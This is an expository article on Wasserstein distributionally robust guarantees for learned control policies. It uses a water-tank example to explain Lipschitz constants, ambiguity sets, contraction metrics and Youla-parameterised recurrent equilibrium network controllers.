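# Wasserstein distributionally robust guarantees for learned control policies

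## Learned controllers and disturbances they were not trained on

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands for it, such as how far to open a valve or how much torque a motor should produce. Engineers now often learn these rules by running a policy many times on recorded or simulated data and adjusting its parameters until it performs well. Every run also includes disturbances, which are outside influences that the policy does not control, such as a gust of wind on a drone or a sudden load on a motor.

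A Wasserstein distributionally robust guarantee puts an upper bound on a learned policy's average cost when the disturbances in use follow a different probability distribution from those in training. The bound holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution, as measured by the Wasserstein metric. Most of the difficulty in using the bound is in supplying the numbers that go into it and knowing whether its assumptions hold.

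### A system with one state

Take a water tank. Let x(t) be the water level at time step t, measured from its target, let u(t) be the water that a pump adds or removes, and let w(t) be the inflow that nobody planned, such as rain. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

A feedback policy computes the command from the measured state. The simplest one here is u(t) = −k x(t), where the number k is the gain: a high level makes the pump remove water, and a larger k makes it remove more. Putting the policy into the first equation gives the closed loop, which is the system and the policy running together:

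x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t) + w(t).

The factor 1 − k is the share of a deviation that remains after each step. With k = 0, the pump is idle, so every disturbance stays in the tank. With k = 1, the pump removes the whole deviation in one step. If k is negative or greater than 2, the factor's absolute value exceeds 1 and deviations grow.

The disturbance trajectory w = (x(0), w(0), …, w(T−1)) is a single vector containing all the outside influences on one run of T steps. It includes the initial level x(0) because the policy does not affect where a run begins. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) uses the same convention. Together, w and k determine everything else in the run. For a given k, the closed-loop map is the function that takes w to the resulting states and inputs.

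The rollout cost c(w) scores a complete run with one number. For the tank, it is the square root of the sum of all squared levels and squared pump commands, the form Herceg and Antunes use, with every weight set to 1. Suppose the tank starts on target, T = 3, and a single surge of size 1 arrives at the first step. With k = 0.5, the levels are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the pump commands are 0, −0.5 and −0.25, and the cost is √1.625, or about 1.27. With an idle pump (k = 0), the cost is 1.73. With full correction (k = 1), it is 1.41, because the level returns to target sooner than with k = 0.5 but this takes more pumping.

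### Fitting the policy, and why the fit can mislead

The designer would like the k with the lowest expected cost under D, the probability law of disturbance trajectories during training. D is usually unknown, and even a known D leaves an expectation over a high-dimensional vector. What the designer has is n sampled trajectories w₁, …, wₙ. Learning therefore minimises the average cost over the sample,

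(1/n) [c(w₁) + … + c(wₙ)].

If the policy is a neural network, thousands of weights take the place of k, but the objective is the same.

Now let D′ be the law of disturbances during deployment. For any fixed policy, the gap between the expected cost in deployment and the average that the designer saw in training splits exactly into two parts:

[expected cost under D′ − expected cost under D] + [expected cost under D − sample average].

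The second bracket is sampling error. Eight recordings of the tank may include no heavy rain. Picking the policy that looks best on those eight recordings makes the error worse, because part of that policy's good score is luck. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (Martin and Belgioioso, 2026) describes how optimisation can amplify errors in an estimated distribution in this way, an effect called the "optimizer's curse". In machine learning it is usually called overfitting.

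More training data from the same distribution reduces sampling error, as a small experiment in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) shows. The experiment simulated a one-state system, much like the tank, over 10 steps, with noise that averaged 0.3 rather than zero. The policy had a gain and a constant offset, and choosing a good offset requires knowing the average noise. After training on 8 noise sequences, the policy with the lowest sample cost was far from a benchmark policy designed using the true average. With 512 sequences, it was close to the benchmark.

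Collecting more data from the training distribution does not reduce the first bracket, which is distribution shift. Suppose the tank's recordings all come from a dry season in which unplanned inflow averages zero, and the policy then runs in a wet season with an extra 0.1 of inflow at every step. The average level settles where the pump's correction equals the new inflow, at 0.1/k above target. For k = 0.5, this offset is 0.2, and it lasts as long as the extra inflow does. Even a million more dry-season recordings would not reveal it.

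Herceg and Antunes tested bounds on the expected cost of learned policies, using a simulated system with two states, position and velocity. They trained the policies on zero-mean Gaussian disturbances, computed upper bounds on expected cost, and then shifted the mean of the disturbances. At every sample size they tried, the bound that allowed only for sampling error fell below the measured cost, while the bound that also allowed for a shift stayed above it. They chose a shift within the distance that the second bound covers, so the test confirms that the bound works as designed but doesn't show that real shifts are that small.

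The two problems can occur together. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, points out that large samples take long simulations or many episodes to collect, and that inaccurate sensors or malicious tampering can make the data unrepresentative however large the sample. Inaccurate sensors cause a shift in the sense used here, because the recorded data follow a different distribution from the one the policy will face.

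### Measuring the change

Bounding the effect of a shift in the disturbances requires knowing how sensitive the cost is to the disturbances and how far their distribution has moved from the training distribution.

The Lipschitz constant L measures the sensitivity. It is the largest ratio of change in rollout cost to change in disturbance trajectory, or equivalently the smallest number for which

|c(w) − c(w′)| ≤ L ‖w − w′‖

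holds for every pair of trajectories w and w′. The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. For the tank with k = 0.5 and T = 3, comparing the single surge with no disturbance at all gives a ratio of 1.27. A steady push, with every entry of w equal to 0.5, has the same length as the surge but gives 1.69. The largest ratio over all pairs is about 1.74. Trying out pairs can only show that L is at least so large, whereas a guarantee needs a number that L certainly does not exceed.

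The Wasserstein distance measures how far the disturbances have moved. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, offer the picture of reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand must move and how far. Probability plays the part of the sand. The version called W₁ is the least average distance over all ways of pairing the two laws:

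W₁(D, D′) = inf E‖w − w′‖,

where the infimum runs over all joint distributions in which w follows D and w′ follows D′.

For example, suppose that under D the tank has a calm run (no disturbance) with probability 0.9 and a run with a single surge of size 1 with probability 0.1, and that under D′ these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Turning D into D′ requires moving at least 0.2 of the probability from "calm" to "surge". The two trajectories are a distance 1 apart, so W₁ = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The related distance W₂ is the square root of the average squared distance, here √0.2 or about 0.45.

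Other measures of difference ignore how far apart the outcomes are. Zhu and colleagues consider two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. The W₁ distance between them is the distance between the points, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities outcome by outcome, is infinite however close the two points are. For a pump, inflows of 1.00 and 1.01 are nearly the same, and the W₁ distance between them is only 0.01, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is still infinite.

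The ambiguity set is the set of distributions that a guarantee covers. Here it contains every distribution D′ with W₁(D, D′) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. With ρ = 0.2, it includes the distribution under which surges are three times as frequent. It also includes one under which surges are as rare as before but three times as large, since that change moves 0.1 of the probability by a distance of 2. The guarantee covers both cases, so nobody has to specify in advance which kind of change will occur.

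With these definitions the central result is

**worst-case expected cost ≤ training cost + Lρ.**

The worst case is taken over the ambiguity set, and "training cost" means the expected cost under D. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) derives this inequality for decision problems in general from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem. For the tank with k = 0.5, the training cost is 0.1 × 1.27, or 0.13, and the bound at ρ = 0.2 is 0.13 + 1.74 × 0.2 = 0.48. The actual expected cost is 0.38 under either of the two shifted laws just described.

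Using the result requires values for L and ρ. L comes from the policy and a model of the system, so an error in the model becomes an error in L. Training data alone cannot show how far deployment will depart from training, so choosing ρ requires other evidence or judgement. The expected cost under D is also unknown. Replacing it with the sample average requires a finite-sample correction, an added term that covers sampling error with a chosen probability. In the bound of Herceg and Antunes, that correction shrinks roughly as 1/√n for a given policy as n grows, while Lρ does not change.

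### Between stochastic and robust control

Before this approach, control theory had two established ways of handling disturbances. In stochastic control, the designer assumes a single distribution is correct and minimises expected cost under it. For the tank, that means relying on the figure of 0.13 without allowing for the possibility that D is wrong. In classical robust control, the designer uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst disturbance in a fixed set. If the set is every trajectory of length at most 1, the tank's worst cost with k = 0.5 is 1.74, regardless of how often the worst trajectory occurs. Kuhn and colleagues say robust solutions can be too conservative because they treat every possibility equally.

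The distributionally robust figure of 0.48 lies between those two, but its guarantee also covers some disturbances that the robust guarantee does not. A surge of size 3 falls outside the robust set, but the ambiguity set allows it if it is rare enough. However, the distributionally robust guarantee bounds only the average cost over many runs, and the cost of a single run can be far higher.

*The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) studies linear systems with quadratic costs and a W₂ ambiguity set around a nominal noise distribution. The optimal controller approaches the standard stochastic controller for the nominal noise as the set's radius shrinks to zero, and approaches the H∞ controller, the standard robust design against disturbances of bounded energy, as the radius grows without limit.

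Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets also fixed a few moments, and sets based on distance from observed data came much later. In control, according to *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2023), the push towards worst-case design followed the discovery that optimal controllers for systems with Gaussian noise and incomplete measurements have no guaranteed stability margin. Yang's 2018 work placed a Wasserstein ball around recorded disturbances and treated control as a game against an adversary who picks the distribution from that ball. Herceg and Antunes added the finite-sample correction for a randomised choice of controller and made the allowance for shift depend on each controller's own L.

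The last step matters for design because L changes with the policy. In the tank example, k = 0.5 has a slightly lower training cost than k = 1 (0.13 against 0.14), but k = 1 has the smaller Lipschitz constant (1.41 against 1.74). At ρ = 0.2, the bound is therefore 0.42 for k = 1 and 0.48 for k = 0.5, and k = 1 has the lower bound at any radius above about 0.04. A designer who minimises the bound at such a radius would choose k = 1 and accept a slightly higher cost if no shift occurs. Martin and Belgioioso studied this extra cost for linear systems with quadratic costs and a W₂ ambiguity set, comparing the robust controller with one designed with full knowledge of the true distribution. The excess cost grows at most linearly with the radius while the radius is small, and at most quadratically beyond that.

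## How a change in disturbances becomes a change in cost

L must be calculated from the closed-loop equations because trial runs cannot establish it. The calculation gives L exactly for a linear system under a linear policy, but only an upper bound for a nonlinear loop. The bound's usefulness depends on whether the loop damps or amplifies deviations.

### Linear systems

Take a linear system with any number of states and inputs,

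x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where A and B are known matrices. (For the tank, both are the number 1.) Stack the states of one run into a single vector x and the inputs into a vector u. Under a linear policy, every state and every input is a weighted sum of the disturbances that have arrived so far, so two matrices describe the whole closed-loop map:

x = Φₓ w and u = Φᵤ w.

For the tank with k = 0.5 and T = 3, the rows of Φₓ are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.5, 1, 0) and (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1). Each disturbance enters at full size and then halves at every step. The zeros are there because a level cannot depend on later inflow. Φᵤ is the first three rows of Φₓ multiplied by −0.5.

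The designer chooses how much each state and input should count. Let Q and R be the matrices of these weights, and let M be the matrix with Q^½ Φₓ on top and R^½ Φᵤ below. The rollout cost is then c(w) = ‖Mw‖, the length of the weighted trajectory. Herceg and Antunes bound its sensitivity in two steps:

|‖Mw‖ − ‖Mw′‖| ≤ ‖M(w − w′)‖ ≤ ‖M‖ ‖w − w′‖.

The first step is the reverse triangle inequality, by which the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference. The second is the definition of the operator norm ‖M‖, the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. No smaller constant works, because both inequalities become equalities when w′ is zero and w points in the direction that M stretches most. So L = ‖M‖, which standard software computes as the largest singular value of M.

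For the tank, M has seven rows and four columns, and its largest singular value is the 1.74 quoted earlier. The worst trajectory is proportional to a starting level of 0.85 followed by inflows of 1, 0.82 and 0.38. All four push the level the same way, so the pump always lags. The last inflow is the smallest because the run ends before it can have any further effect. L increases with the horizon but levels off at about 2.24.

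### Which closed-loop maps a policy can achieve

Since L depends only on Φₓ and Φᵤ, a designer might prefer to choose those matrices directly and work out the policy afterwards. This is the idea of System Level Synthesis. Not every pair of matrices is possible, because the system's own dynamics link states to inputs. Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, give the exact condition. Let 𝒜 and ℬ be block-diagonal matrices that repeat A and B once per time step, and let Z be the matrix that moves every block one step later. (An unused input at the final step makes the sizes match.) The dynamics of the whole run are then

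x = Z𝒜 x + Zℬ u + w.

Substituting x = Φₓ w and u = Φᵤ w, and requiring the equation to hold for every w, gives

(I − Z𝒜) Φₓ − Zℬ Φᵤ = I.

Every causal linear policy produces a pair that satisfies this equation, as the substitution shows. The converse also holds, which makes the method useful because a designer can pick any block-lower-triangular pair that satisfies the equation and recover a policy that produces it. The equation forces the diagonal blocks of Φₓ to be identity matrices, so Φₓ has an inverse and the policy u = Kx with K = Φᵤ Φₓ⁻¹ is well defined. Under this policy the dynamics become (I − Z𝒜 − ZℬK) x = w. The matrix on the left equals [(I − Z𝒜)Φₓ − ZℬΦᵤ] Φₓ⁻¹, which is Φₓ⁻¹ by the constraint, so x = Φₓ w. The policy may vary with time and use all past states.

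In the tank example, setting Φₓ = I means that each level reflects only the newest disturbance. The constraint then requires Φᵤ = −I up to the final step, which is the full correction k = 1. Setting Φₓ = 0 would mean that disturbances never affect the level. No Φᵤ satisfies the constraint in that case, because the pump cannot cancel inflow before it arrives.

The constraint is linear in the unknown matrices and ‖M‖ is a convex function of them, so finding the causal linear policy with the smallest L is a convex problem, and a solver can find its global minimum. Herceg (2026) points out in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* that if the policy is written in terms of a feedback gain K, trajectories depend on powers of A + BK, which makes the design problem non-convex. *A System Level Approach to Controller Synthesis* (2016) proves the corresponding theorem for stabilising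 controllers over an infinite horizon.

### Why the cost is not squared

Control engineers usually minimise the square of this cost, ‖Mw‖². Herceg lists the reasons: quadratic costs fit the standard tools for proving stability, give the classical linear regulator an explicit solution, and keep many design problems convex. But the squared cost has no finite Lipschitz constant, as factoring the difference of two squares shows:

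‖Mw‖² − ‖Mw′‖² = (‖Mw‖ − ‖Mw′‖)(‖Mw‖ + ‖Mw′‖).

The first factor is at most L‖w − w′‖, but the second grows without limit as the disturbances grow. In the tank with k = 0.5, raising a single surge at the first step from 0 to 1 adds 1.6 to the squared cost. Raising it from 10 to 11 adds 34, and raising it from 100 to 101 adds 327. The unsquared cost rises by 1.27 in all three cases.

Under a W₁ ambiguity set with ρ = 0.2, starting from a calm tank, a surge of any size s may occur with probability 0.2/s. It adds 0.2 × 1.27, or about 0.25, to the expected unsquared cost regardless of s. It adds about 0.33s to the expected squared cost, and because s can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected squared cost over the set is infinite.

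If every disturbance trajectory has Euclidean norm at most r, the squared cost is Lipschitz with constant 2‖M‖²r. For the tank, this constant is about 6 at r = 1 and 61 at r = 10. The other remedy is to measure the shift with W₂, which is covered with the proof of the worst-case cost bound.

### Nonlinear systems

With a neural network as the policy, or a plant that is itself nonlinear, no fixed matrix M describes the run. What remains available is a bound on one step at a time. Write the closed loop as

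x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t),

where f combines the plant and the policy, and x includes any internal memory that the policy keeps. Suppose f is Lipschitz in the state with constant a, so that ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ a‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of states. Now compare two runs with disturbances w and w′. After one step, the gap between them is at most a times the old gap plus the new difference in disturbances:

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ a ‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ + ‖w(t) − w′(t)‖.

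Applying this repeatedly, a disturbance difference that arose s steps before the latest one counts with weight aˢ. If the runs start from the same state and the disturbances differ by at most d at each step, the gap after T steps is at most

(1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹) d.

The same sum bounds the incremental gain from disturbance to state, which is the length of the stacked difference in states divided by the length of the stacked difference in disturbances. This follows from a standard inequality for convolutions. A difference in starting states adds one more term, aᵀ.

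For a below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − a), however long the run, so the gain is at most 2 when a = 0.5 and at most 10 when a = 0.9. At a = 1, the sum equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to the horizon. For a above 1, the sum grows exponentially with the horizon, reaching about 138,000 after 100 steps when a = 1.1.

A more careful calculation would hardly help in that last case. For a linear loop with one state and a factor of 1.1, a constant disturbance of 1 does produce a deviation of about 138,000 after 100 steps. The exact gain in Euclidean length is about 72,000, so even a radius of 0.01 would add about 720 to the bound on expected cost, making the guarantee correct but useless. The guarantee can still be useful over a short horizon, since the sum for a = 1.1 over 5 steps is only 6.1.

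Getting from the states to the cost takes one more factor. If the policy has Lipschitz constant ℓ and all the cost weights are 1, the inputs of the two runs differ by at most ℓ times the difference in states, and so

L ≤ √(1 + ℓ²) / (1 − a).

For the tank with k = 0.5, both ℓ and a are 0.5 and the bound is 2.24. The exact L levels off at the same value on long horizons, so in this example the bound from the step-by-step argument is tight in the limit. The bound is rarely this tight for nonlinear loops, since the worst a may apply only in a small part of the state space.

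### Contraction in a suitable metric

Requiring a < 1 in ordinary distance is stricter than necessary. Consider two tanks in series. The upstream tank is four times as wide as the downstream one, and in each step half of any surplus in the upstream tank drains into the downstream tank, which in turn loses half of its own. Let x₁ be the downstream level and x₂ the upstream level, both measured from their targets. Because the downstream tank is narrower, draining half a unit of level from the upstream tank raises the downstream level by 2:

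x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 2 x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t).

A deviation of 1 in the upstream tank grows to length 2.06 after one step, so the step expands Euclidean distance. Its Lipschitz constant is 2.12, so the geometric sum grows without bound as the horizon lengthens. But the water drains, and the same deviation shrinks to length 2.02 after two steps, 1.51 after three and 0.63 after five.

Measuring volume instead of level removes the difficulty. If a unit of upstream level counts four times as much as a unit of downstream level, the largest possible ratio in one step falls to 0.81. Any two runs under the same disturbances then get closer in this metric at every step.

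Contraction is the general form of this property. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, define a system as contracting if any two runs with the same inputs satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β αᵗ ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖

for some rate α below 1 and some overshoot β. The rate fixes how fast the runs eventually converge, and the overshoot allows for a temporary increase in the gap. A loop with a < 1 in Euclidean distance has β = 1 and α = a.

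For a linear loop with closed-loop matrix A, a weighted length √(xᵀPx) contracts at rate α when

AᵀPA ⪯ α²P,

meaning that α²P − AᵀPA has no negative eigenvalues. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, note that finding a suitable P for a given α is a semidefinite feasibility problem, which standard solvers handle. A suitable norm exists for every stable linear system, even one whose step expands Euclidean distance.

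For nonlinear systems the metric may vary with the state and with time. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, replace A by the derivative of the step and require the inequality at every state. Let m₁ and m₂ be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the metric matrix over all states. If a disturbance of size at most d acts at every step, the gap it opens between a disturbed and an undisturbed run is at most

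√(m₂/m₁) · d / (1 − α).

The overshoot factor √(m₂/m₁) comes from converting distances in the new metric back into ordinary ones. For the two tanks, it is 4 and the bound on the gain is 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21. The true gain over a long run is about 8.5. Counting the upstream level five times instead of four lowers the bound to 19, so the guarantee depends on the choice of metric even for the same physical system. Tsukamoto and colleagues describe a convex optimisation method that searches for a metric with a small steady-state bound, partly by keeping m₂/m₁ small. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) has the same overshoot factor in its continuous-time guarantee for learned policies.

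Contraction may also hold only in part of the state space. Davydov and Bullo explain that the usual consequences then apply to runs inside a convex region that the dynamics never leave. The main difficulty is finding such a region. This restricts distributionally robust guarantees, because a W₁ ambiguity set includes distributions with rare disturbances large enough to push the state out of any bounded region. A guarantee that uses a local L therefore also needs a limit on the size of the disturbances.

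### Averaging the contraction rate

A single rate α describes the slowest contraction anywhere, but many nonlinear loops pull distant states together much faster than nearby ones. Work on this point mostly uses continuous time, where the state follows dx/dt = v(x) and a rate λ > 0 means that the distance between any two runs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). *Wasserstein Contraction of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Bouvrie and Slotine, 2019) extended this statement to distributions. If two copies of a noisy system start from different distributions, the Wasserstein distance between them decays at a rate set by the contraction of the noise-free dynamics.

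In July 2026, Baheri (2026), in *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows*, replaced the worst-case λ in the noise-free version of this bound by an average. For two states x and y, the local rate λ(x, y) is the rate at which their distance is shrinking at that moment, relative to the distance itself. Pair the states of the two starting distributions in the way that is optimal for W₂, and let each pair move with the flow. The effective rate at time t is

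λ_eff(t) = E[λ(x, y) ‖x − y‖²] / E‖x − y‖²,

so pairs that are far apart count most. The proof is short. The squared distance of each pair changes at the rate −2λ(x, y)‖x − y‖², and averaging over all the pairs shows that the mean squared distance decays at exactly 2λ_eff. W₂ can be no larger than the root of this mean, because it is the minimum over all pairings. Hence the W₂ distance at time t is at most its starting value multiplied by exp(−∫λ_eff), where the integral runs from 0 to t.

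Baheri's main example is v(x) = −x − x³, a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The worst-case rate is 1, which applies near the origin, but the local rate for the pair of points −3 and 3 is 10. For two normal distributions, one centred at −3 and the other at 3, the effective rate starts at about 15 and falls towards 1 as both distributions gather near the origin. In simulations with the cubic term halved, the new bound nearly coincided with the true distance, while the old bound was far above it.

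The averaged bound is never worse than the old one. Even for a nonlinear system, though, the average can equal the worst case if the dynamics are linear wherever the two distributions put their probability. Baheri therefore slightly overstates the improvement in describing it as strict for every nonlinear system.

The larger limitation for the guarantee Lρ is that the theorem compares two distributions of the starting state under identical dynamics, so it covers changes in the entry x(0) of the disturbance trajectory but not in later disturbances. The effective rate also depends on both distributions, and the deployment distribution is unknown. A bound for an ambiguity set would need the lowest effective rate over the set, which could be close to λ again if the set includes shifts that move only states near the origin.

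Another theorem in the same paper covers persistent noise. A d-dimensional system with worst-case rate λ, driven by white noise of intensity σ, has a long-run mean squared deviation of at most dσ²/(2λ). Baheri shows that an average rate can replace λ in this bound too. In simulations, the variance was below the worst-case bound at all four noise levels, and the gap widened as the noise grew. This supports the view that worst-case constants overstate the sensitivity of nonlinear loops, but it applies to a fixed noise law, not to a shift from one law to another.

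Two papers from October 2026 define contraction directly for distributions. *Wasserstein Contraction of Stochastic Systems on Manifolds* (2026) uses an overshoot and a rate, as in the definition for single runs, and gives a sufficient condition for noisy systems. *Intrinsic Contraction Theory and Stabilization of Probability Measures on the Wasserstein Space* (2026) requires contraction only for displacements of probability distributions, whereas Bouvrie and Slotine require it for every small displacement of the state.

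### A small constant for the policy is not enough

The policy's Lipschitz constant, ℓ, is much easier to control than the loop's constant, L, because it involves no model of the plant. In the experiments of *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024), policy networks with small Lipschitz bounds were significantly more robust to disturbances, random noise and adversarial attacks. This result does not carry over to every plant, because L depends on both the policy and the plant.

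The tank is an example of this. When the pump is idle, ℓ = 0, the smallest possible value, but L is 2.9 at T = 3 and about 65 at T = 100. With full correction, ℓ = 1 and L is 1.41 at every horizon.

An unstable plant makes the conflict sharper. Suppose deviations double at each step unless the policy intervenes:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

When the plant doubles deviations at each step, a policy with Lipschitz constant ℓ can reduce the gap between two runs by at most ℓ times its size, so the gap is multiplied by at least 2 − ℓ. Any policy with ℓ < 1, linear or neural, therefore lets deviations grow exponentially. The stronger feedback u = −1.5x lowers the factor to 0.5 and the gain from disturbance to state to 2. If the plant instead halves deviations by itself, every policy with ℓ < 0.5 keeps the factor a below 1, but a policy with a larger ℓ may not.

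The second case is an instance of the small-gain theorem, which guarantees that a feedback loop is stable if the gains of its two parts multiply to less than 1. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses a different argument for policies that imitate an expert. Its stability theorem requires bounds on the learned policy's Lipschitz constant and on its distance from an expert policy that already stabilises the system. The theorem treats the learned policy as a perturbation of the expert policy and relies on the expert policy for stability.

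Barbara and colleagues give an example in which a contracting plant and a Lipschitz policy form a loop that stops contracting under a constant disturbance. The plant halves the absolute value of its state at each step and adds the command and the disturbance, so it contracts on its own. A copy of the plant's model, run without the disturbance, predicts each measurement, and the policy responds to the prediction error with a Lipschitz constant of 5. Without disturbances, runs from two different starting points converge. When both runs have a constant disturbance of 2, they settle into different trajectories.

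The failure occurs because, in this nonlinear plant, the policy's commands influence the prediction error to which the policy then reacts. Barbara and colleagues prove that the gap between the runs stays within a range proportional to the disturbance, which is a weaker guarantee than a Lipschitz bound. They also prove that, if the base loop is already contracting and Lipschitz, the failure cannot occur when the plant is linear or when the policy measures the full state and has an exact model. The neural controllers with a built-in bound rely on this kind of structure.

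## Neural controllers with a built-in bound on sensitivity

Gradient training updates a network's weights thousands of times, and an ordinary training objective does not prevent an update from destabilising the closed loop. Adding a stability constraint to the training problem, or checking the loop after every step, takes a lot of computation for large networks. Another approach is to use a family of controllers that keeps the loop stable for every setting of the weights. Ordinary gradient methods can then search the family without constraints, and the loop is stable even if training stops early.

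### Feeding back the prediction error

Barbara and colleagues build such a family from the Youla parameterisation, a long-established tool of linear control theory. They start with a conventionally designed base controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer, a model that receives the same commands as the plant, predicts each measurement. The trainable part is a dynamical system called the Youla parameter. It takes the difference between the measurement and the prediction and outputs a correction, which the controller adds to the base command.

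In the tank with k = 0.5, the command becomes u(t) = −0.5 x(t) + r(t), where r(t) is the correction. The model predicts a level of x(t−1) + u(t−1), so the prediction error is

e(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1) = w(t−1).

The error equals the latest unplanned inflow (or x(0) at the start), whatever the correction was. Since the correction cannot influence its own input, the trainable part adds no new feedback loop. The tank therefore stays stable with any stable Youla parameter, however strongly it responds. In the common "residual" design, the network receives the level itself, so each correction changes the level, which changes the next correction. Guaranteeing stability then requires limiting the network's gain, as in the small-gain theorem.

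The same structure gives a bound on L. The tank's base loop has an L of at most 2.24, and a change in the corrections changes the states and commands by at most twice its own length. If the Youla parameter has Lipschitz constant γ, the triangle inequality gives

L ≤ 2.24 + 2γ.

For other plants, the second term also contains the Lipschitz constant of the map from disturbances to prediction errors, which is 1 here.

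This bound can be loose. With r(t) = −0.5 e(t), so that γ = 0.5, the controller becomes the full correction k = 1. The bound is then 3.24, but the true L is 1.41, which is lower than without the correction. The gap arises because the correction cancels part of the base controller's response, and the triangle inequality does not account for cancellation. A designer who compared controllers by this bound would wrongly conclude that every correction makes the loop more sensitive.

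### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, as the Youla parameter, and call the complete controller a Youla-REN. A REN has an internal state q and a layer of neurons with outputs p. With z(t) standing for q(t), p(t) and e(t) stacked into one vector, its equations are

q(t+1) = W₁ z(t) + b₁,
p(t) = σ(W₂ z(t) + b₂),
r(t) = W₃ z(t) + b₃.

The activation function σ acts on each neuron separately and has a slope between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do. Because p(t) appears on both sides of its equation, the controller must solve for it at every time step, which can be slow in large models. Multilayer perceptrons, ordinary recurrent networks and stable linear filters are special cases of this architecture.

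A linear filter with one state shows how to impose the bound. Let q(t+1) = a q(t) + b e(t), with output r(t) = q(t). Its Lipschitz constant is |b|/(1 − |a|) when |a| is below 1, and the filter is unstable when |a| exceeds 1. If the optimiser adjusted a and b directly, one step could take it over that line. It can instead adjust two unrestricted numbers θ₁ and θ₂, with

a = tanh θ₁ and b = γ(1 − |a|) tanh θ₂.

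The Lipschitz constant is then γ|tanh θ₂|, which is below γ for all values of θ₁ and θ₂.

Because the slope of σ is limited, a REN is contracting, with Lipschitz constant at most γ, if a certain symmetric matrix built from its weights, γ and some auxiliary variables is positive definite. A matrix of the form XᵀX + εI with ε > 0 is positive definite for every X, so Revay, Wang and Manchester, who designed the REN, optimise X without constraints and compute the weights from it. The condition reduces expressive power only slightly, since contracting RENs can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system, but it is hard to combine with sparse structures such as convolutions.

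### Where the Lipschitz bound fails

The tank is an easy case because it is linear and the controller measures its full state. Barbara and colleagues studied three difficulties: nonlinear dynamics, sensors that reveal only part of the state, and the requirement that the loop be contracting and Lipschitz. They assume an observer that is contracting and matches the plant exactly when there are no disturbances. Where the loop must be Lipschitz, they also assume that it already is so under the base controller. Any two of the difficulties are manageable together, but all three are not:

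| Plant | Measurements | Requirement | Guarantee for the trained loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Partial | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Full state | Contracting and Lipschitz | Contracting and Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Finite gain | Finite gain |
| Nonlinear | Partial | Contracting and Lipschitz | Only the weaker "d-tube" property |

Finite gain means that the length of the output is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the disturbance, plus a term that depends on the starting state.

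In a linear plant, the correction enters the plant and the observer in the same way, so it cancels out of the prediction error. A nonlinear plant can spoil the cancellation, as in the earlier example with the absolute value. With x̂ for the predicted state, the prediction error there follows

e(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| − 0.5|x̂(t)| + w(t).

The next error is 0.5e + w if x and x̂ are both positive, and −0.5e + w if both are negative. A strong enough correction makes both negative, which changes the next error and therefore the next correction.

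In the example, the Youla parameter is r = min(2.5 − 5e, 0) and the constant disturbance is 2. One run starts at x = 0 and another at x = 2, both with x̂ = 0. After one step, the first run is at x = 2 with x̂ = 0, where the second began, so from then on it repeats the second run one step late. Both settle into a cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3, after which the gap between them never falls below 7. The two disturbance trajectories differ only in their first entry, by 2, but the difference between the runs accumulates at every step, so no single L can hold for every horizon.

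The d-tube property still holds. It bounds the distance between a disturbed and an undisturbed run by a constant times the norm of the disturbance, plus a term for the initial states. For two disturbed runs, this gives a bound proportional to ‖w‖ + ‖w′‖, whereas a Lipschitz bound is proportional to ‖w − w′‖. If both disturbances have norm 10 and their difference has norm 0.2, the tube bound is 20 times the constant and the Lipschitz bound is 0.2 times the constant.

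A designer can limit the loss of the Lipschitz property in two ways. Without disturbances, the loop's response to known inputs, such as reference signals, remains Lipschitz, so Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating disturbances as accurately as possible and passing the estimates to the controller as known inputs. Alternatively, the designer can lower γ until its product with the incremental gain from correction to prediction error is below 1, which makes the loop Lipschitz again by the small-gain theorem. The gain to prediction error is typically much smaller than the gain from correction to measurement, so the Youla design can use a larger γ than a residual one.

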